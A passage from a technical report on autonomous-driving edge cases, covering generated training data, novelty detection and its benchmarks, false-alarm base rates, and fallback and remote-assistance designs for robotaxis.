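Simulators can produce training scenes that are too rare to record and too dangerous to stage. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a dataset built around emergency vehicles, sudden lane changes by other cars, poor visibility and pedestrians who take unusual paths. A language model turns a written request into a simulated world, and the simulator runs it many times with variations. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) likewise supplements real recordings with simulations of hard and rare scenes.

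A conventional simulator can show only what its programmers have modelled. A learned world model trains on real footage and then generates new video, so it can add weather and lighting that nobody programmed. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) reports that training on such video improves detection and driving, especially in difficult scenes.

*M4World* used the truck with the trees for a controlled test. It fine-tuned its generator on the few real clips, mixed half and half with ordinary driving so that the generator could still produce other scenes. It then generated 500 ten-second clips of such trucks in varied surroundings and trained two detectors, one on 50,000 real clips and the other on the same clips plus the generated ones.

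| Training data | Tree trucks detected | Accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The generated clips made up 1 percent of the data and did not measurably worsen detection of common objects. This is encouraging, but the test contained only 99 labelled boxes. A camera that takes ten images a second could collect that many from a single truck in ten seconds, so the boxes may show very few trucks. The result would also be weaker evidence if any of those trucks appeared in the clips used to train the generator. No third detector was trained on the few real clips repeated many times, so it is unclear how much the generator itself contributed.

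Generated video can also add missing camera angles to real footage. Ordinary dashcams record many strange events, but only from the front, and many driving models need views from several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates how the car moved and generates the missing side and rear views. The researchers fine-tuned an existing driving model on different mixtures of data and had it drive through rare events in a simulator.

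| Added training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and rare scenes, all views real | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare scenes, side views generated | 0.748 | 0% |

Generated side views were almost as useful as real ones, which could make a lot of dashcam footage usable. Most of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise seems to come from the random clips. The rare scenes added 0.032 with generated views and 0.048 with real ones. The test contained only rare events, so it doesn't show how performance on ordinary driving changed.

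A model can also learn the wrong thing from generated scenes. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a generator steered towards danger may optimise a crude proxy for it and produce scenes that are physically or behaviourally implausible. It may also keep producing a narrow group of corner cases. The survey says there is still no standard way to measure whether generated data covers the long tail or makes driving safer.

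### What the finder never selects

The main objection to these search methods is that each selects only the scenes that raise its own score. Bolte's score leaves out the mattress, the fitted density ranks thin fog as nearly normal, and Waymo's rules depend on labels from software that may have missed the object. Each round of searching and retraining then adds more of the scenes the method already catches. The model improves on those scenes, and its test score also rises if the same method chose the test scenes.

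Several results count against the strongest version of this objection. The fitted density flagged snow, night and Indian roads without having been given examples of them. In Kowol and colleagues' experiment, the second driver saw the original view, so they could notice a pedestrian missing from the network's output and know that it mattered. Methods with different weaknesses can also catch cases that the others miss, which is a good reason to combine written rules, distance from the training data and human reports.

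Developers can check a finder by having people review a random sample of what it rejected, but this takes a lot of work. If one mile in 3,000 is unusual and the finder catches 90 percent of those miles, about one rejected mile in 30,000 is unusual. By the 3/N rule, reviewers would have to watch about 90,000 rejected miles for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one unusual mile. At 25 miles per hour, that is 3,600 hours of video.

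### Whether the repair carries over

The second half of the objection is that a detector retrained to recognise trucks carrying trees may still miss one carrying hay or scaffolding. The *M4World* test included no trucks with these other loads, and the score on ordinary objects doesn't show whether the detector would recognise them.

Kowol and colleagues tested on 21 new critical scenes, so their result is modest evidence that repairs carry over to new scenes. But the same two people had produced the test and training scenes in the same simulator, so the two sets may have resembled each other closely.

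Liu and colleagues trained a model on rare scenes from NVIDIA's recordings, then added scenes from Waymo's dataset, again with generated side views. The added scenes improved the model's performance in some kinds of scene and worsened it in another.

| Rare events in the test | Score before adding Waymo's scenes | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon vehicles | 0.717 | 0.765 |
| Cyclists | 0.662 | 0.689 |
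| Work zones | 0.935 | 0.950 |
| Complex intersections | 0.747 | 0.699 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the datasets, since Waymo's has few intersections where people or traffic cones direct the cars and NVIDIA's has many. Scores at intersections fell by about as much when the researchers used Waymo's real side views, so the generator didn't cause the drop. The collision rate at intersections also rose from 0 to 12.5 percent, though that may be a single crash in eight cases.

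Comparisons between Waymo's public entries also don't show clearly whether adding datasets helps. Xu and colleagues say that extra datasets clearly helped models built on language models. Yet one such model, HMVLM, scored 7.74 after training only on Waymo's dataset, while another, AutoVLA, scored 7.56 after training on two additional datasets. The models also differed in other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the extra data.

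A better retest would keep some variants of a rare case out of the training data and use them only for testing. For example, engineers could train on trucks carrying trees and test on trucks carrying hay. If the score rises only for trucks carrying trees, they have fixed only one kind of rare case, and fixing them one at a time reduces the overall risk slowly because there are so many kinds.

Schmidt and colleagues say that a case stops being a corner case once it is in the training data, but a model can still fail on it. Under Koopman, Kane and Black's 2019 definition, a case stops being an edge case only when engineers have dealt with it. They have to identify it before a vehicle encounters it in service, but they don't have to retrain the model to deal with it. For example, if a team learns that its detector can't recognise a truck covered in branches, it can make the car keep its distance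 from any large object that lidar detects, or keep the fleet off logging roads until a new model passes testing.

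## Recognising unfamiliar inputs in operation and limiting harm

Vehicles will encounter some rare cases before developers find them, however thoroughly the developers search. The vehicle's software then has to flag the input as unfamiliar within moments, and the vehicle needs a response that limits harm if the model is wrong.

### Signs that an input is unfamiliar

The simplest detector flags an image if the model's probability for the most likely class falls below a threshold. *AOE* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.88 for this method when a network trained on ten classes of small photographs is tested on separating them from similar new classes. For a network trained on 100 classes, the AUC is 0.80. The method can't catch inputs on which the model is confidently wrong, such as the flooded road that the small classifier described earlier would label "wet" with near certainty.

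Disagreement between networks or sensors is another sign of an unfamiliar input. Engineers can train several networks from different random starting points and flag inputs on which their outputs differ. Breitenstein and colleagues also list a version that needs less computation, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. But networks trained on the same images can share the same gap and give the same wrong answer. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together. If lidar measures something solid in the lane where the camera software detects empty road, one of them must be wrong, and caution is warranted even before the car can determine which.

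A detector can also measure how far an input lies from familiar examples. Schmidt and colleagues did this using a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that the network calculates from each image.

### One scoring rule in full

Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, used distance to look for strange scenes in a driving simulator. A large pretrained network, DINOv2, divides each camera image into 256 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers. Before the car drives, the software stores the patches from scenes that the car is known to handle. For a new patch x, the score is

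s(x) = −max over n of (x · n) / (‖x‖ ‖n‖)

where n runs over all the stored patches. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The rule finds the most similar stored patch and puts a minus sign in front, so a higher score means a stranger patch. The software flags the patch if s(x) is above a threshold τ. (The formula printed in the paper takes the best match over the whole image, but one patch of ordinary sky would then make any scene look familiar, and the paper's maps of anomalies require a score for each patch.)

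Suppose each patch had only two numbers and the store contained (4, 3) and (1, 0). A new patch (3, 4) has similarities of 0.96 and 0.6, so its score is −0.96. A patch (0, 1) has similarities of 0.6 and 0, so its score is −0.6. With a threshold of −0.8, the software flags only (0, 1).

To set the threshold, engineers score familiar images and choose a value that most of them stay below. They must compare each image only with images from other drives, because neighbouring images from one drive are nearly identical. Including them would make familiar scenes look closer to the stored images than they will in use, and the threshold would be too strict.

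A threshold that rarely flags familiar patches can still raise false alarms in most images, because it applies to every patch. If it flags 1 percent of familiar patches, independently of one another, 92 percent of ordinary images will contain at least one flagged patch. Ronecker and colleagues therefore discard small isolated groups of flagged patches. In another version, they first outline each object and average its patches, so the software scores whole objects.

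### Benchmark results

Detectors usually score well on tests in which the unfamiliar images come from a separate collection. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images in the validation set that showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although the original annotators had assigned each of them a class. One image labelled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

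This test measures the share of novel images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to flag 5 percent of familiar images as novel. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined 21 detectors with eight networks, and the best pair accepted 64.4 percent of the novel images. With the best detector for each benchmark, one of the networks accepted 65.0 percent here, compared with 1.2 to 48.2 percent on older benchmarks.

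Models that match images with text did better when the researchers gave them names of things outside the 1,000 classes. The best of them accepted 51 percent of the novel objects as familiar when it used names suggested by a language model, but only 6 percent when it used the objects' correct names. Its representation therefore already distinguished most of these objects from the familiar classes, and the detector lacked only the right names, which developers can't supply for objects nobody has thought of.

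The test is hard partly because it was built from images that had already misled people, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label. Confusing two species of fish is harmless on the road, but confusing other similar things, such as a worker's stop sign and a permanent one, can matter.

Other kinds of data have given worse results. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector trained without examples of unfamiliar inputs had a median AUC within 0.01 of chance. In medicine, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) found that detection in skin images depended on the colour of the foreign object, and that moving the threshold didn't remove this bias. A hospital's detector could therefore have a good average score and still regularly miss foreign objects of one colour.

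### Features the model never learned

A network may represent only what its training task required, as in the earlier example of the stop sign in a road worker's hand. The National Academies give this as the reason no novelty detector can be perfect. If a new object differs from known ones only in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar one.

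In the scoring rule above, the new patch and a stored patch would then have almost the same 384 numbers. Their similarity would be close to 1, so the new patch would score close to −1, the score for the most familiar patch possible. No threshold could separate the two, and a better formula wouldn't help because the numbers don't capture the difference between them.

Developers currently train on the most varied data they can get, which makes such blind spots rarer but can't rule them out. Testing can't rule them out either. Engineers can hold back some unusual objects from training and count how many the detector flags, but the result applies to future objects only if those objects resemble the ones held back. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before a system goes into use.

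### Familiar things in rare combinations

Many corner cases combine familiar objects in unfamiliar ways, so a detector that looks for strange objects may miss them. Ronecker and colleagues tested two such combinations, a stop sign on a billboard and traffic lights on the back of a truck, along with unfamiliar objects such as a robot. They compared their own detectors with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that can describe images.

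| Detector | Stop sign on a billboard: caught / false alarms | Traffic lights on a truck: caught / false alarms | New objects: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% / 3% | 30% / 6% | 62% / 8% |
| Distance, by patch | 4% / 33% | 37% / 38% | 57% / 33% |
| Distance, by object | 17% / 11% | 54% / 17% | 37% / 18% |

GPT-4o and the patch detector both did much better on new objects than on stop signs on billboards. The store of familiar patches included stop signs and billboards, so each part had a close match. The patch detector sometimes caught a truck only because the truck was an unfamiliar model. Scoring whole objects helped with combinations of familiar objects, but still missed 83 percent of the stop signs on billboards.

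Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested combinations by generating pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position. All but one of the established detectors they tested had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. Their method uses a language model to list the parts of each kind of object, finds those parts in the image, and checks whether their arrangement matches that in stored examples. It reached 0.94 on the generated pictures, but 0.75 on real photographs that they regrouped by shared parts.

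This is a large improvement, but with the threshold set to flag 5 percent of familiar images, the method accepted 46 percent of the impossible objects. It also processed only 1.5 images a second, compared with 89 for a simple detector. A handle inside a cup is also a simpler problem than a person holding a stop sign on a pole. In that scene each object is intact, and only the relation between them changes what a car should do.

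Another approach is to check whether the car's behaviour suits the situation. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that used a vision-language model to predict, from the start of a driving clip, whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compared this prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it flagged 77 percent of the wrong actions and 12 percent of the right ones.

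The average does not show that the monitor was worse at catching the errors more likely to hurt someone. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane. That variant also took a median of 47 seconds per clip, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 630 metres in that time. For now, the method is better suited to searching recordings than to use in a moving car.

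Detectors can miss slow events in a similar way. According to *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a detector that scores each image separately can flag an unusual texture but misses a vehicle gradually drifting out of its lane, because the detector has no information about movement.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector than these would produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10 inputs in a million are novel, and a detector catches 95 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. It catches 9.5 novel inputs and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

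π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of inputs that are novel, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false alarm rate. Here the result is about 1 in 1,050. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

If a camera supplies the inputs at ten images a second, a million of them represent about 28 hours of driving, and the car would have a false alarm every ten seconds. The threshold used in the benchmarks flags 5 percent of familiar images, which would produce five times as many false alarms. At that threshold, the best of the 21 detectors tested on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures would catch fewer than 4 of the 10 novel inputs and raise 50,000 false alarms.

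Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a hospital sends flagged scans to a radiologist, the same 1 percent rate means one extra reading per 100 scans, which may be acceptable. A car that brakes hard every ten seconds would be useless, and dangerous to the traffic behind it.

### Second looks and cheap responses

A system can wait for several alarms in a row before it acts. The table shows the effect on the same million inputs, assuming each novel object stays in view long enough and the detector's misses are independent.

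| Alarms in a row before the system acts | Novel inputs caught | False alarms, if errors are independent | False alarms, if each one recurs 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 1 | 6,400 |

Three looks would nearly solve the problem if their errors were independent. But successive images show much the same scene, so a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. The last column is therefore more realistic for images taken a tenth of a second apart.

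*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on systems that act over many steps and found that a detector could distinguish abnormal from normal behaviour but still be slow to cross its alarm threshold. A detector's AUC doesn't measure this delay.

A second look at an unfamiliar object is more useful if the car changes its view first. The National Academies describe a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, which may let the camera recognise the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is new and looks able to move, the car should give it a very wide margin. Slowing down gives the car more time and information and makes any collision less severe.

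A mild response also does little harm when the alarm is false. If only 1 alarm in 1,050 is real, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 1,050 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Easing off the accelerator for two seconds may meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a busy road probably doesn't. Engineers can therefore program the vehicle to slow slightly at the first alarm, and to stop or call for help only if the uncertainty remains at closer range.

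Koopman gives an example from his own driving. He saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something seemed odd, before he understood what he was seeing. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash that Koopman couldn't see. He notes that he would have caught the leash if he had driven between them.

### Simpler functions and refused conditions

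If the system is still unsure after slowing down, it can hand control to a simpler function that engineers can check thoroughly. For a car, this could be conventional code that brakes for anything solid in its path, however it is classified. In Tempe, such a function would not have had to decide whether Elaine Herzberg was a vehicle or a bicycle. This design also gives the learned model less control over the brakes, as the Navy's engineers recommended for functions that could cause a catastrophe.

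The simple function can also miss hazards. Its designers might have it ignore anything less than 10 centimetres high so that the vehicle doesn't brake for leaves and plastic bags, but the vehicle would then drive over a fire hose. The function must also work in the conditions in which the main model fails, so it adds little as a backup if it relies on the same dazzled camera.

A system can also refuse to operate outside its design domain. The National Academies want a separate detector for this. For a motorway system, the detector might use satellite positioning to check that the vehicle is on a motorway and a camera to check for darkness, fog or rain. Engineers train it on examples from all around the edge of the domain. They must choose a threshold that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms. The camera part is a learned model, so it will sometimes be wrong.

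Detecting conditions outside a system's operating domain is easier than general novelty detection because the developer knows what to look for. Independent teams can list these conditions and collect test data for them. Some checks don't need a learned model, since a clock, a map and a weather service can be enough to keep a car off a flood-prone road during a storm. But refusing to operate outside the domain doesn't protect against rare events inside it, such as a person kneeling on a dry street at noon.

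### Asking a person

Koopman doubts that driverless taxis can work without remote assistants, except under tight operating limits, because there are too many edge cases to train for. He sets out four requirements for making remote assistance safe.

The vehicle has to detect when it needs human help, and it will not request help if its model is confidently wrong. This is the novelty detection problem again, which Koopman considers far from solved.

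**The assistant has to understand the scene.** A live picture may not show whether a person lying on the ground tripped or was hit by the car, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. The assistant may need to replay what happened before the call.

**A remote assistant needs enough time and control to help.** Koopman estimates that the assistant could take tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 270 metres in 20 seconds, so it has to reduce the danger itself before the assistant can help. Company policy may also forbid the assistant from moving the car remotely.

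Remote assistants must rarely be wrong. A car requests help with the colour of a traffic light because its own software cannot classify it with confidence, so it has no good way to reject a wrong answer. Companies therefore need to train, qualify and monitor their assistants.

If each of the four requirements held independently in 95 percent of cases, all four would hold in only 81 percent. In his slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) adds two practical conditions, a reliable connection and a skilled person who is free to answer. He also wants assistants to be able to pass a problem to someone with more authority.

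According to Koopman, operators compare asking an assistant for help to phoning a friend for advice. They say that assistants have no safety role and that the computer rejects bad advice. Koopman replies that anyone whose answer changes what the car does affects safety. The Austin incident supports him, because the car acted on an assistant's wrong answer and passed a school bus. The operators could still be right that the car avoids collisions without help, since that is a different task from deciding whether a bus's signals are on. We also can't tell from one incident how often assistants are wrong, or how many violations their correct answers have prevented.

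Staffing depends heavily on the detector. Suppose a car calls for help after two alarms in a row, with independent errors. The 100 false alarms in 28 hours come to 3.6 calls an hour per car, and at two minutes each, one assistant could serve about eight cars. A fleet of 3,000 would need 360 people on duty just to answer false alarms. If the cars wait for a third alarm, four people are enough, though the fleet misses slightly more of the novel inputs. An operator thus has a financial reason to make its cars ask for help less often, since it saves money immediately and may not see the extra missed cases for years.

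These averages also assume that calls arrive evenly, which they did not in the San Francisco power cut. In his slides, Koopman treats staffing for mass disruptions and remote-control delay as issues companies still have to settle. His "tens of seconds" is an estimate, and neither the slides nor his essay on edge cases gives a measured response time or a ratio of assistants to vehicles.

### When stopping is dangerous

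Stopping is often the safest fallback for a car on a quiet street, but on a motorway, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. Stopping on a railway crossing or in rising water is more dangerous still. At a fire, a stopped car can block fire engines. Adejumo and colleagues based their test cases on documented incidents, including some in which robotaxis interfered with active fire scenes. If hundreds of cars stop at once, they can block the roads that ambulances need. A drone can't shut down in mid-air, so its fallback has to be another manoeuvre, such as returning to a safe landing place.

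Moving off again can be dangerous too, since there may be a person under the car after a collision. Koopman's slides list deciding whether the car may move after a collision as one of the remote roles that carry safety responsibilities.

The vehicle therefore needs to be able to choose where to stop without help, because the connection may fail in the same emergency. A car on a railway crossing should clear the tracks first, even if it can't reliably identify what lies beyond them. Choosing where to stop depends on the same sensors and models that have just proved unreliable. If the software can't tell a flooded road from a wet one, it may not recognise a flooded lay-by either. Developers can reduce this dependence by marking safe stopping places on the map in advance and keeping the car on routes where one is always close.
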